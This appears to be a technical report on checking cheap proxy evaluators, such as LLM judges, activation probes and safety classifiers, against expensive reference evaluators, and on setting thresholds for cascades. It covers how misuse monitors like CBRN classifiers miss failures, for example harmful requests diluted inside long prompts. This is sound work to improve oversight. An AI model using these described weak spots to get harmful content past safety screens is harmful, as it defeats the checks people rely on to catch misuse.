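Most proxies return a score, and a developer may want to compare several proxies before choosing a threshold for any of them. If the reference evaluator also gives graded scores, rank correlation measures how similarly the two order the outputs. Spearman's version ranks the outputs by each evaluator's scores. If *d* is the difference between an output's two ranks and there are *n* outputs without ties,

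rank correlation = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 when the proxy and the expensive evaluator put the outputs in the same order, and −1 when their orders are reversed. Only the order counts, so a harsh proxy and a lenient one can both do well. Its main weakness for screening is that it covers the whole range of quality. In the running example, 99.6% of all pairs of outputs contain only sound ones, so a proxy could get a high correlation by ordering those well while ranking the failures in the wrong place.

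Rank correlation is better suited to comparing whole models. Thakur and colleagues had judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. A crude check for whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the text had a pi of only 0.64 with human markers, but its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with theirs. Its mistakes were similar from model to model, so they hardly affected the order. Ranking models closer in ability would have been a harder test. Choosing among several answers to one prompt needs a correlation calculated within each prompt, because a proxy that only distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones can still correlate well with the expensive evaluator across prompts.

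The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound output, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect proxy, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. But at least half of the area comes from false positive rates above 50%, where a screen would send most outputs to review.

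Two proxies with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of failures at a low false positive rate. One hypothetical proxy scores 80% of failures above every sound output but cannot distinguish the other 20% from sound outputs. A second spreads all the failures evenly among the top-scoring fifth of sound outputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches 80% of failures and the second catches 5%.

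Recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, distinguishes these proxies. The developer sets the threshold so that 1% of the sound outputs score above it, then measures the share of failures that score above it. McKenzie and colleagues used this measure to show that their probes fell behind language models, although the two were about equal overall. The measure is easy to understand and relates directly to the reviewers' workload, but it depends on one point on the curve. If the validation set has 1,000 sound outputs, only the ten highest-scoring ones determine the threshold at 1%, and at 0.1% it depends on a single output, which may be an odd one.

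Cunningham and colleagues found recall at a single false positive rate too noisy, and plain AUROC unreliable at the low rates that matter in use. They therefore took the area under the curve with the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives an average recall:

log-space AUROC = (1 / ln 100) ∫ *r*(*f*) d*f* / *f*, from *f* = 0.001 to *f* = 0.1

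Here *r*(*f*) is the recall at false positive rate *f*. The ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% each get half the weight. In plain AUROC, the first range gets less than a hundredth of the weight. The two hypothetical proxies have equal AUROC but log-space values of 0.80 and 0.11.

The limits of the range should be chosen to match how many false alarms reviewers can handle. In the running example, a range of 0.1% to 10% means about 100 to 10,000 false alarms per 100,000 outputs. The measured false-alarm rate also depends on which sound outputs are in the validation set. Cunningham and colleagues included many harmless prompts that look harmful, and they expect far fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

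### How the validation sample limits the result

A random sample of outputs can in principle be used to estimate every measure so far, but when failures are rare, it contains very few failures. Developers therefore often sample equal numbers of outputs that the proxy flagged and outputs that it passed. This sample gives direct estimates of precision and the false omission rate, because each concerns only one group. Recall depends on both groups, so estimating it also requires knowing each group's share of the full set of outputs.

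*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) validated a judge this way. In this benchmark, AI agents answer long series of data-analysis questions, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compares each answer with a correct one. Three people checked 450 of the model's verdicts. Xu and colleagues meant to split these equally between answers marked right and wrong, but the published counts are 221 and 229. In this report's terms, the judge is the proxy, the people are the reference evaluator, and a wrong answer is a failure.

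| | People: wrong | People: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong (flagged) | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| Judge: right (passed) | 22 | 207 | 229 |

Agreement is 93.1% and kappa is 0.86. Precision is 212 out of 221, or 95.9%, and the false omission rate is 22 out of 229, or 9.6%. It is tempting to read recall from the first column, as 212 out of 234, or 90.6%. But that column mixes the two groups in proportions that the researchers chose. If the judge flags a share *s* of all outputs,

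recall = *s* × precision / (*s* × precision + (1 − *s*) × false omission rate)

The five models in the study averaged about 41% correct by the judge's marking, so *s* was roughly 59%. Recall was therefore about 93%, which is close to the uncorrected figure because the real proportions of correct and incorrect answers were not far from equal.

Suppose the same 450 counts had come from a judge that flags only 5% of outputs. Out of 100,000 outputs, it would flag 5,000, including about 4,800 failures, and pass 95,000, including about 9,100 failures. Its recall would be 34%, but agreement would still be 91%, and kappa would be 0.47. Each of the 22 misses in the sample would represent about 415 outputs, so a few more or fewer misses would change the recall estimate considerably. Deciding how many failures a recall estimate should be based on is harder when failures are rare.

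Testing the proxy on known failures and known sound outputs measures its recall and false positive rate directly. Estimating its precision also requires a realistic base rate of failures. The recall figure applies only to the kinds of failure that someone had already found.

The people in the audit of *LongDS-Bench* saw the question, the correct answer and the agent's answer, but not the judge's verdict. If they had seen the verdict, they might have deferred to it when unsure, which would have inflated the agreement. Another part of the study gives some idea of how large this effect can be. An AI agent had sorted the wrong answers by type of error, and people checked two sets of 200 labels. Those who chose a type without seeing the agent's label agreed with it 81.5% of the time. Those who saw the label and its supporting evidence, and judged whether it was appropriate, agreed 89.0% of the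 time. This was not a controlled comparison because the sets were different, but Xu and colleagues picked the second set partly for its borderline cases, which should have lowered agreement.

### The human ceiling

Only one person checked each of the 450 verdicts, so the audit doesn't show how often two people would have disagreed or how many of the 31 mismatches were human errors. Without knowing this, it is hard to tell whether 93% agreement is good. On the trivia answers that Thakur and colleagues used, three people agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so a judge at 93% would be clearly worse than a person. The people who labelled instructions for How2Judge agreed with one another less than 90% of the time, so 93% would be surprisingly high there.

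The ceiling also depends on whether the proxy is compared with individual labels or with a majority vote. Suppose three raters choose between two labels, each is correct on 80% of outputs, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of outputs, and their majority vote is correct on 89.6%. A perfect proxy would agree with a single rater on 80% of outputs and with the majority on 89.6%. Each of the three raters agrees with the majority on 84% of outputs, partly because their own vote counts toward it. A fourth, equally accurate rater would agree with it on only 74%. So a proxy that agrees with the majority on 74% of outputs looks ten points worse than the three raters, even though it is as accurate as each of them.

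Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this problem by leaving out each rater in turn. Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs. For each output, it compares how well the model's label and the excluded rater's label match the remaining raters' labels. The model's advantage rate is the share of outputs on which it matches them at least as well as the excluded rater does. The rater's advantage rate is calculated the same way with the roles swapped, so ties count for both. The model beats that rater if its rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus a margin that allows for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half the raters after a correction for running several tests.

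On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. These results depend heavily on the margin, since nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3 and almost none did with one below 0.05. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the raters are crowd-workers and 0.2 when they are experts, whose time costs more.

Like percent agreement, the basic test can mislead when some labels are rare. In one set of ratings of text summaries, 89% of the majority scores were a 5 out of 5. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the raters on most summaries. A screen that flags nothing could pass for the same reason. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each output in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. This makes the comparison fair, but it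 doesn't add examples of the rare labels. With one failure among 100 outputs, the failure carries as much weight as the 99 sound outputs together, and by their formula the effective sample size is about four.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people labelled different outputs. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, swaps one for the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the swap. The model passes if we can be confident enough that the swap raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. The test is strict when people agree closely. On one set of image captions, human alpha was 0.87, so alpha had to fall by less than 0.013. The best model lowered it to 0.85 and failed. Because alpha corrects for chance, a model that never flags anything should also fail if the sample contains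 failures and people agree on them.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, when people barely agree, there is little consensus for a model to contradict. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

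A model that passes either test is an acceptable substitute for a typical rater on a typical output, but a developer building a screen needs to know how the model performs on the few outputs that are failures.

When the reference evaluator is itself a language model, its consistency similarly limits agreement, because a proxy cannot reliably match verdicts that the reference evaluator does not reproduce. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) separates verdicts that change when someone rewords the safety policy from those that change between runs anyway. It makes sense to run the reference evaluator twice on part of the validation set to measure the second kind of change.

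### What a single figure hides

Thakur and colleagues chose trivia because it is easy to mark, and nearly all their judges had high percent agreement with people. Llama 3 8B agreed well over 80% of the time, although its pi was only 0.59. Even the best judges, with a pi of about 0.88, gave some models total scores up to 5 points away from the human ones. Thakur and colleagues also report gaps of more than 10 points for judges with over 90% agreement. Both figures cannot describe the same set of answers, because two markers' totals cannot differ by more than the share of answers they disagree on, so the agreement figures may be averages over several models.

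The warning is still sound, because disagreements cancel out in the total only if they go in opposite directions. The judges tended to mark answers correct in uncertain cases. The screen in the running example is too strict instead. It agrees with the reference evaluator 95% of the time, but its flagging rate is 26 times the failure rate.

Overall agreement can also hide a type of error that the judge often misses. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the wrong answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. Some judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question.

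Later work on newer judges has found similar differences. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two classifiers that label a model's written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful, using 10,276 cases where the model had received a hint. The classifiers agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28. For hints that invited the model to flatter the user, agreement was 57% and kappa was 0.06, barely above chance. The type of hint with the highest agreement, 82%, did not have the highest kappa.

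*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one contained a planted error. On 139 difficult pairs, the two judges best at noticing a missing qualification were among the three worst overall. A developer worried about omitted safety warnings could easily have picked the wrong judge by choosing the one with the best overall accuracy.

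### Which measures to report

Because safety labels are often uneven, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement side by side. For a screen, it is more useful to publish the four counts (failures flagged, failures passed, sound outputs flagged, sound outputs passed) and explain how the developer drew the sample. A reader can then calculate any measure that uses a threshold and adjust it to a different base rate. Which other measures to report depends on what the proxy is for.

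| Use of the proxy | Measures to report | Validation sample |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing proxies before setting a threshold | Log-space AUROC, over false positive rates that reviewers can handle | Known failures and several thousand ordinary sound outputs |
| Screening outputs | Recall for each kind of failure, false positive rate, and precision at the real base rate | Random samples of flagged and passed outputs, reweighted |
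| Estimating a model's failure rate | The proxy's rate minus the reference evaluator's | Random outputs from that model |
| Ranking models | Rank correlation across models | Outputs from models of similar ability |
| Choosing among answers to one prompt | Correlation within each prompt | Several answers to each prompt |
| Replacing a human rater | Result of an alternative annotator test, with the agreement among people | About 100 outputs, each with at least three human labels |

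## Setting the threshold and sending cases up to the expensive evaluator

A developer with a tested proxy has to decide which outputs to judge with the proxy alone and which to send to the reference evaluator. That decision determines most of the system's cost and limits how many failures the system can catch.

### Two ways to divide the outputs

The screen in the running example uses a flag-and-escalate design with one threshold. It clears outputs that score below the threshold and escalates the rest for review, so no output is blocked on its score alone.

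The alternative is to use two thresholds. The proxy clears outputs that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to the expensive evaluator. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) describes a document filter called ScaleDoc that works this way. A cheap model labels every document whose score lies outside a band, and a large language model labels the rest. Many cascades use a single confidence threshold, which is equivalent when there are only two possible verdicts. For example, if the proxy's verdict stands whenever its probability for that verdict is at least 0.9, the two thresholds on the probability of failure are 0.1 and 0.9.

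Two thresholds work well when both verdicts are common, but the upper threshold is hard to use when failures are rare. Suppose the developer in the running example wants 90% of automatically blocked outputs to be real failures. Even if half of the 200 failures score above the upper threshold, at most 11 of the 99,800 sound outputs can do so. The lower threshold of a symmetric pair causes a more serious problem, because it clears an output with a 9% chance of being a failure, 45 times the average risk.

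### What a cascade costs

If *c*₁ is the cost of scoring an output with the proxy, *c*₂ the cost of a reference verdict, and *e* the escalation rate (the share of outputs that go up), then

cost per output = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

If the proxy costs a hundredth of a cent per output and the reference evaluator costs one cent, the running example comes to $10 for the proxy and $51.70 for 5,170 reviews, compared with $1,000 for reviewing everything. Halving the proxy's price would save $5, while halving the escalation rate would save about $26.

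When the proxy is itself a language model, it can account for most of the screening cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for conversations that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each classifier reads the response together with the request. In the paper's first cascade, a small model read every conversation and sent about 10% to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost about three times as much to run. The cascade therefore cost 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43, times as much as running the larger classifier on every conversation. The small model accounted for 77% of that cost, so a cheaper second stage would have saved little.

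For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the small model with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that the system protects. The probe takes almost no computation and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total down to about 0.055. The formula predicts a reduction by a factor of 7.9, and they report roughly 8. The production system uses 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

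The cascade scores an escalated conversation with a weighted sum of two raw scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the second-stage classifier, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic without blocking any queries. It would have refused 0.05% of all queries, or about one in 110 of those that the probe escalated.

Kim and colleagues also count the cost of the reference verdicts needed to train the proxy and choose the threshold. This cost hardly matters for a service with endless traffic, but for a single collection of 10,000 documents, 1,000 verdicts cost a tenth as much as full review. Escalated cases may also be more expensive than average, because a reasoning model may use more tokens on them, so *c*₂ should be the average cost of the escalated cases.

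### The limit on recall

In the flag-and-escalate design, a failure has to get past neither stage, so the proxy has to flag it and the reference evaluator has to confirm it. If the proxy flags a share *r*₁ of failures and the reference evaluator confirms a share *r*₂ of those,

recall of the cascade = *r*₁ × *r*₂

The recalls of the two stages multiply, so the combined recall can never exceed *r*₁. In the earlier example, two stages with 90% recall together caught 81% of failures. Replacing the reference evaluator with a perfect one would raise that only to 90%. With two thresholds, the limit is the share of failures that score above the lower one, because the proxy's decision on everything below it is final. The upper threshold reduces the number of reviews but cannot recover a failure that the proxy has cleared.

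For this reason, recall figures for deployed screens need careful reading. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the proxy's threshold so that it flagged "the vast majority" of examples from internal tests. They also tested a probe on its own, with a threshold high enough that it refused only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that threshold, it missed about 1.4% of stored attempts to obtain harmful information. A probe that only escalates cases can use a much lower threshold, so it should miss fewer attempts, but the standalone test did not measure its recall in the cascade.

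OpenAI's fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, and a reasoning model then decides whether the content breaks the policy. This escalates many harmless biology questions, but recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes the same two tiers in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, for both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reported a figure of 84% on one test set for the monitor on ChatGPT agent, a model that, as a precaution, it treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry. If that is the combined recall of both tiers, each tier caught at least 84% of the failures that reached it, but the combined figure does not show which tier missed more.

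### A threshold from costs

The formulas so far give the consequences of a threshold, and a developer can choose one by comparing the cost of review with the cost of a miss. Let *p* be the probability that an output is a failure, *L* the loss if it reaches the user, and *c* the cost of review. Passing the output costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *c*, assuming that the reference evaluator catches every failure it reads. Review is therefore worthwhile when

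*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*

(If the reference evaluator catches only a share *r*₂, the threshold rises to *c*/(*r*₂*L*).)

Suppose a human review costs $1 and a miss costs $50, so an output is worth reviewing only if its chance of failure is above 2%. In the running example, reviewing all 5,170 flagged outputs costs $5,170 and prevents 180 misses worth $9,000. But if the 1,170 highest-scoring outputs contain 140 of those failures, the other 4,000 contain only 40, an average failure probability of 1%. Reviewing those 4,000 costs $4,000 and prevents a loss of only $2,000. The developer would do better to raise the screen's threshold and review only the top 1,170, although recall would then fall from 90% to 70%.

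A larger loss lowers the threshold, to 0.02% if a miss costs $5,000. The 94,830 outputs that the screen passes have an average failure probability of 0.021%, so it would be worth reviewing all of them too. This would cost $94,830 and prevent 20 misses worth $100,000. With losses that high, the screen saves money only if it can identify outputs with a failure probability below 0.02%.

A developer with two thresholds also needs to know *B*, the cost of blocking a sound output. Blocking without review is cheaper than review when (1 − *p*)*B* < *c*. If blocking a sound output costs $5, the developer would block outputs with a failure probability above 80% and review those between 2% and 80%.

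These rules need calibrated probabilities. A proxy trained on a balanced set gives scores that are far too high for real traffic, as the earlier correction for the base rate showed. At a base rate of 0.2%, such a proxy would give a score of about 0.91 to an output with a 2% chance of being a failure. A developer who set the threshold at 0.02 would review outputs with as little as about a 1 in 24,000 chance of being failures.

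Off-the-shelf safety classifiers are also often badly calibrated. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* tested 18 of them on 10 benchmarks and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy at that confidence. The gaps ranged from 6% to 28%, and recalibration brought most of them below 2.5%. After recalibration, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% less cost. But an average gap of 2.5% is still larger than the 2% threshold in the example, and an average over all outputs may not reflect the gap for the few scores near the threshold.

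### A threshold from labelled cases

A developer who doesn't trust the probabilities can choose a threshold by counting errors on labelled cases. The scores then only need to rank the proxy's likely mistakes below its likely correct verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turns this into a method with a statistical guarantee and applies it to judges that pick the better of two answers.

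1. Collect a calibration set, which is a random sample of cases with human verdicts.
2. Run the judge on each case and record its verdict and its confidence.
3. Choose a target *α*, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and *δ*, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails.
4. At a very strict confidence threshold, count the cases that the judge would settle, *n*, and its errors among them, *k*.
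5. Calculate the highest true error rate *R* that is still compatible with the count, meaning that the chance of *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases is at least *δ*. This is the exact binomial upper bound.
6. If the bound is at most *α*, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop at the first threshold that fails and use the last one that passed.

For example, take a calibration set of 500 cases with *α* and *δ* both at 10%.

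| Confidence threshold | Cases settled | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 7.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 280 | 23 | 8.2% | 10.7% | Fail, stop |
| 0.80 | 330 | 32 | 9.7% | | Not tested |

The developer uses a threshold of 0.90, so the judge settles 40% of cases and the rest go to the expensive evaluator. Based on observed error rates alone, the developer would have chosen 0.80, and the judge would have settled 66%. A starting threshold that settles fewer than 22 cases is too strict, because it fails here even if the judge makes no errors.

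Testing many thresholds normally makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The usual correction is to make every test stricter, which is wasteful. Steps 4 to 6, called fixed-sequence testing, avoid this correction. The method can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most *δ*.

A judge can settle more cases when its confidence better predicts its errors. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was too confident that its judgments would match people's, so they prompted it five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. On a set of text summaries, this reduced the calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. Five prompts with randomly labelled examples reduced it to 0.079, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over prompts rather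 than from simulating people.

They then arranged three judges by price, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own threshold. With a target of 90% agreement on the summaries, the cascade decided 55.7% of cases and left the rest undecided. The two cheaper models made over half of those decisions. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 90% guaranteed by a *δ* of 10%. Using GPT-4 Turbo alone with a threshold based on observed error rates decided slightly more cases, 57.7%, but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. Treating the model's confidence as the true probability of agreement met it in 42%.

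Jung and colleagues guarantee the average rate of agreement on the cases that the judge settles, as long as future cases resemble the calibration set, but they do not guarantee recall. If a proxy settles 95,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the running example with a guaranteed agreement of 99%, the guarantee allows 950 disagreements. There are only 200 failures, so even the screen that flags nothing would qualify. To guarantee recall, a developer has to count how many failures in a calibration set the proxy passes and apply the binomial bound to that count. If the proxy passes none of 22 failures, the developer can be 90% confident that recall is at least 90%, but a random sample would need about 11,000 outputs to contain 22 failures.

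When the calibration set is small, the upper bound also makes the developer escalate cases that the proxy would have got right. Kim and colleagues add a safety margin only at scores where they have few labels. Together with a better proxy, this made their document filters 1.6 to 2.0 times faster than the best earlier method on each of three collections, with a target of 90% accuracy. The filters met the target on 95% of queries. Accuracy here means agreement with the large model's verdict, which Kim and colleagues treat as the truth.

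### A refinement for more than two answers

Jung and colleagues' method becomes less useful when the judge must pick the best of many answers. The judge divides its probability among all of them, so a high probability for its top choice is a weaker sign that people would agree. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter confidence threshold went with lower agreement. For one large judge on the summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds when it chose among 5 answers, and in 34% when it chose among 20. Random ordering would give about 50%.

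The first stage of their solution makes a shortlist. For each calibration case, the developer notes where the judge ranked the answer that people preferred. If that answer was in the judge's top three in 90% of cases (with a small correction for the size of the calibration set), a shortlist of three will contain the preferred answer at least 90% of the time. In the second stage, the judge picks one answer from the shortlist if that answer scores far enough ahead of the others, and otherwise the case goes to the expensive evaluator. The developer sets the required lead with the same binomial bound and fixed sequence.

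If the shortlist misses the preferred answer in at most a share *α* of cases, and the pick from a good shortlist is wrong in at most a share *ε*, agreement on settled cases is at least (1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), or 90.25% when both are 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is no worse for cases where the judge has a clear favourite. In the paper's tests, this assumption held approximately, and the two stages together settled many more cases than the single-stage method.

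### A commercial judge in front of GPT-6

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade with current models. The first stage is JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe AI that takes instructions and a case and returns a probability for each possible verdict, without writing text. The second stage is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. TypeSafe AI does not disclose JEV's size or training data, so Li and colleagues could not rule out that the benchmarks were in JEV's training data.

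JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgements, while GPT-6 cost $12.18, or 277 times as much. JEV typically answered in 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 for GPT-6. On 4,850 judgements from three public benchmarks, JEV ranked eighth of fifteen language-model judges, averaging 1.7 points behind GPT-6. It matched GPT-6 on some tasks and did much worse on others.

| Task | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences between two answers (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
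| Whether supplied evidence supports an answer (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Whether a final answer matches a known one | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Difficult questions with objective answers (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Subtle errors, both answers in the same style (RM-Bench) | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| Subtle errors, the worse answer more elaborate (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 90.1% |

JEV did well when the verdict was evident from the text and badly when it had to work something out. In results pooled across benchmarks, it trailed GPT-6 by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. It matched GPT-6 at finding visible bugs, but not at finding bugs that required tracing what the program does.

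The benchmark labels may make JEV look slightly better than it is. Without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, a team member re-examined cases in which either judge had disagreed with the labels. On JudgeBench, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disputed cases and with JEV in one. On a 400-pair subset of RewardBench, GPT-6 was 3 points ahead.

JEV's errors matter less in a cascade if its confidence is low when it makes them. Li and colleagues showed it each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. When the average confidence was at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs. These confident errors made up 19% of its errors on RewardBench and 11% on JudgeBench, so escalating every pair below 0.9 would send up most of its errors.

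When the worse answer in an RM-Bench pair was more elaborate, JEV was wrong 7.9% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. When it had to detect invented facts in general prose with no evidence to check against, it was right only 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its errors were no less confident than its correct verdicts, so no threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4 was right only 56% of the time on this task, so escalating to it would not have helped either.

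### Choosing and testing JEV's threshold

Li and colleagues used 96 labelled pairs to choose the first threshold. They decided in advance to take the lowest one at which the cascade's accuracy was within two points of GPT-6's. This gave a threshold of 0.9, which they then applied to 1,610 other pairs.

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,340 | 270 | 1,610 |
| Escalated | 24.8% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
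| JEV alone | 92.8% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| Cascade | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Cost relative to GPT-6 | 27% | 67% | 41% |

The overall result depends on the mix of benchmarks, and 83% of the pairs come from the easier one. The cost is also higher than the escalation rate suggests. If all pairs were equally expensive to judge, the formula would give about 32% of GPT-6's cost at JEV's prices. The actual figure is 41%, mainly because JEV escalates JudgeBench pairs most often, and those pairs are also more expensive to judge with GPT-6.

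A low-priced model did not always make a good first stage. With the same selection rule, GPT-4.1 mini was so rarely confident that its cascade cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone on JudgeBench. Gemini 3 Flash was confident far more often, but its cascade lost 4.4 points on that benchmark. Li and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the main results. They also found six open-weight models about as accurate as JEV, so a developer may not need JEV itself, though they did not test those models in a cascade.

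The choice of second-stage evaluator also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 on the public benchmarks at half the price, so a developer could have halved the bill by switching models, without any cascade. But with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second stage, the selection rule gave a threshold of 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from that benchmark, and the rule made no allowance for sampling error in the observed loss.

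In repeated simulations, thresholds chosen from the observed loss exceeded the two-point limit 40% to 50% of the time, however many labels were available. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a lower confidence bound. For each labelled case, *d* is 1 if the cascade is right and GPT-6 wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. With *d̄* for the average, *s* for the standard deviation and *n* for the number of cases, the rule accepts a threshold only if

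*d̄* − 1.645 *s*/√*n* ≥ −0.02

If the cascade loses two cases out of 100 and gains none, the observed loss is exactly two points. The simpler rule accepts this result, but the stricter rule rejects it because the lower bound is −4.3 points. In the simulations, the stricter rule broke the limit about 5% of the time with 96 labels, and 0.6% of the time with a separate threshold for each benchmark.

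The bound is only approximate. If the cascade and GPT-6 are right on exactly the same cases in the sample, *s* is 0 and the bound puts the loss at 0. By the exact binomial method of Jung and colleagues, zero losses in 100 cases are still compatible with a true loss rate of 3%. A developer with few labels should probably use the exact method.

For the final test, Li and colleagues fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it live on two new sets of difficult questions. They used 100 labelled pairs to choose each threshold, which came out at 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time, while the cascade and GPT-6 were both right 90.2% of the time. The cascade escalated 74% of pairs and cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6. At the earlier threshold of 0.9, it would have cost 62% as much and been half a percentage point less accurate. The cascade was hardly faster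 than GPT-6, with a median time of 1.87 seconds compared with 1.91.

So when the cheap judge was weak, the procedure stayed accurate but lost most of the savings. With only 570 pairs, the true difference from GPT-6 could be as large as 0.7 points in either direction. Every pair also contained one correct and one incorrect answer, so these figures don't show how the procedure would perform when failures are as rare as one in 500.

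### When a cascade beats its expensive member

On RewardBench, the cascade was 1.27 points more accurate than GPT-6, although GPT-6 was its more capable member. The two systems give the same verdict on every escalated case, so any difference comes from the cases that JEV settles:

gain over the reference evaluator = share settled × (proxy's accuracy − reference evaluator's accuracy, both on the settled cases)

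JEV settled 75.2% of these pairs, so it must have been about 1.7 points more accurate than GPT-6 on the pairs it settled, a net gain of 17 pairs out of roughly 1,000. A weaker judge can do this because it only has to be more accurate than the stronger one on the cases where it is confident.

The gain disappears if the two judges make the same mistakes on the settled cases. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of the 2,332 cases where JEV was completely certain. The gain can also become a small loss on harder tasks, as on JudgeBench, where the cascade was two pairs worse than GPT-6. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from errors in the benchmark's labels, since the human re-examination favoured GPT-6 more than the labels did. If the reference evaluator's verdict is correct by definition, as in Kim and colleagues' work, no cascade can beat it.

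In a flag-and-escalate screen, overall accuracy can rise while recall falls. Suppose the reference evaluator in the running example has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If it reviews all 100,000 outputs, it misses 20 failures and blocks 998 sound outputs, which makes 1,018 errors. If it reviews only the outputs the proxy flags, it receives 4,990 sound outputs and blocks about 50 of them, provided the two evaluators' errors are independent. The cascade then makes only 88 errors, but 38 of them are missed failures, almost twice as many as the reference evaluator misses alone. If instead the proxy flags all 998 sound outputs that the reference evaluator would wrongly block, the cascade makes 1,036 errors, and its only advantage is its lower cost.

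## Failures the cheap scorer misses and the expensive one would catch

A screen with 90% recall misses one failure in ten, and these misses tend to cluster in particular kinds of output, such as very long documents, conversations where a fault only shows after several turns, and answers that look right until someone checks the calculation. The reference evaluator could recognise many of these failures, but it never receives them because the proxy scores them too low.

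### Short harmful passages in long texts

A probe scores each token (a word or part of a word), then pools these scores into one score for the whole text. For example, a probe might give 5 to each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to every other token, with the screen flagging any text whose pooled score is above 0.

| Text | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average of 10 neighbouring tokens |
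|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a 40-token prompt | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Same request in a 1,000-token prompt | −0.88 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless 1,000-token prompt with one stray token at 5 | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |

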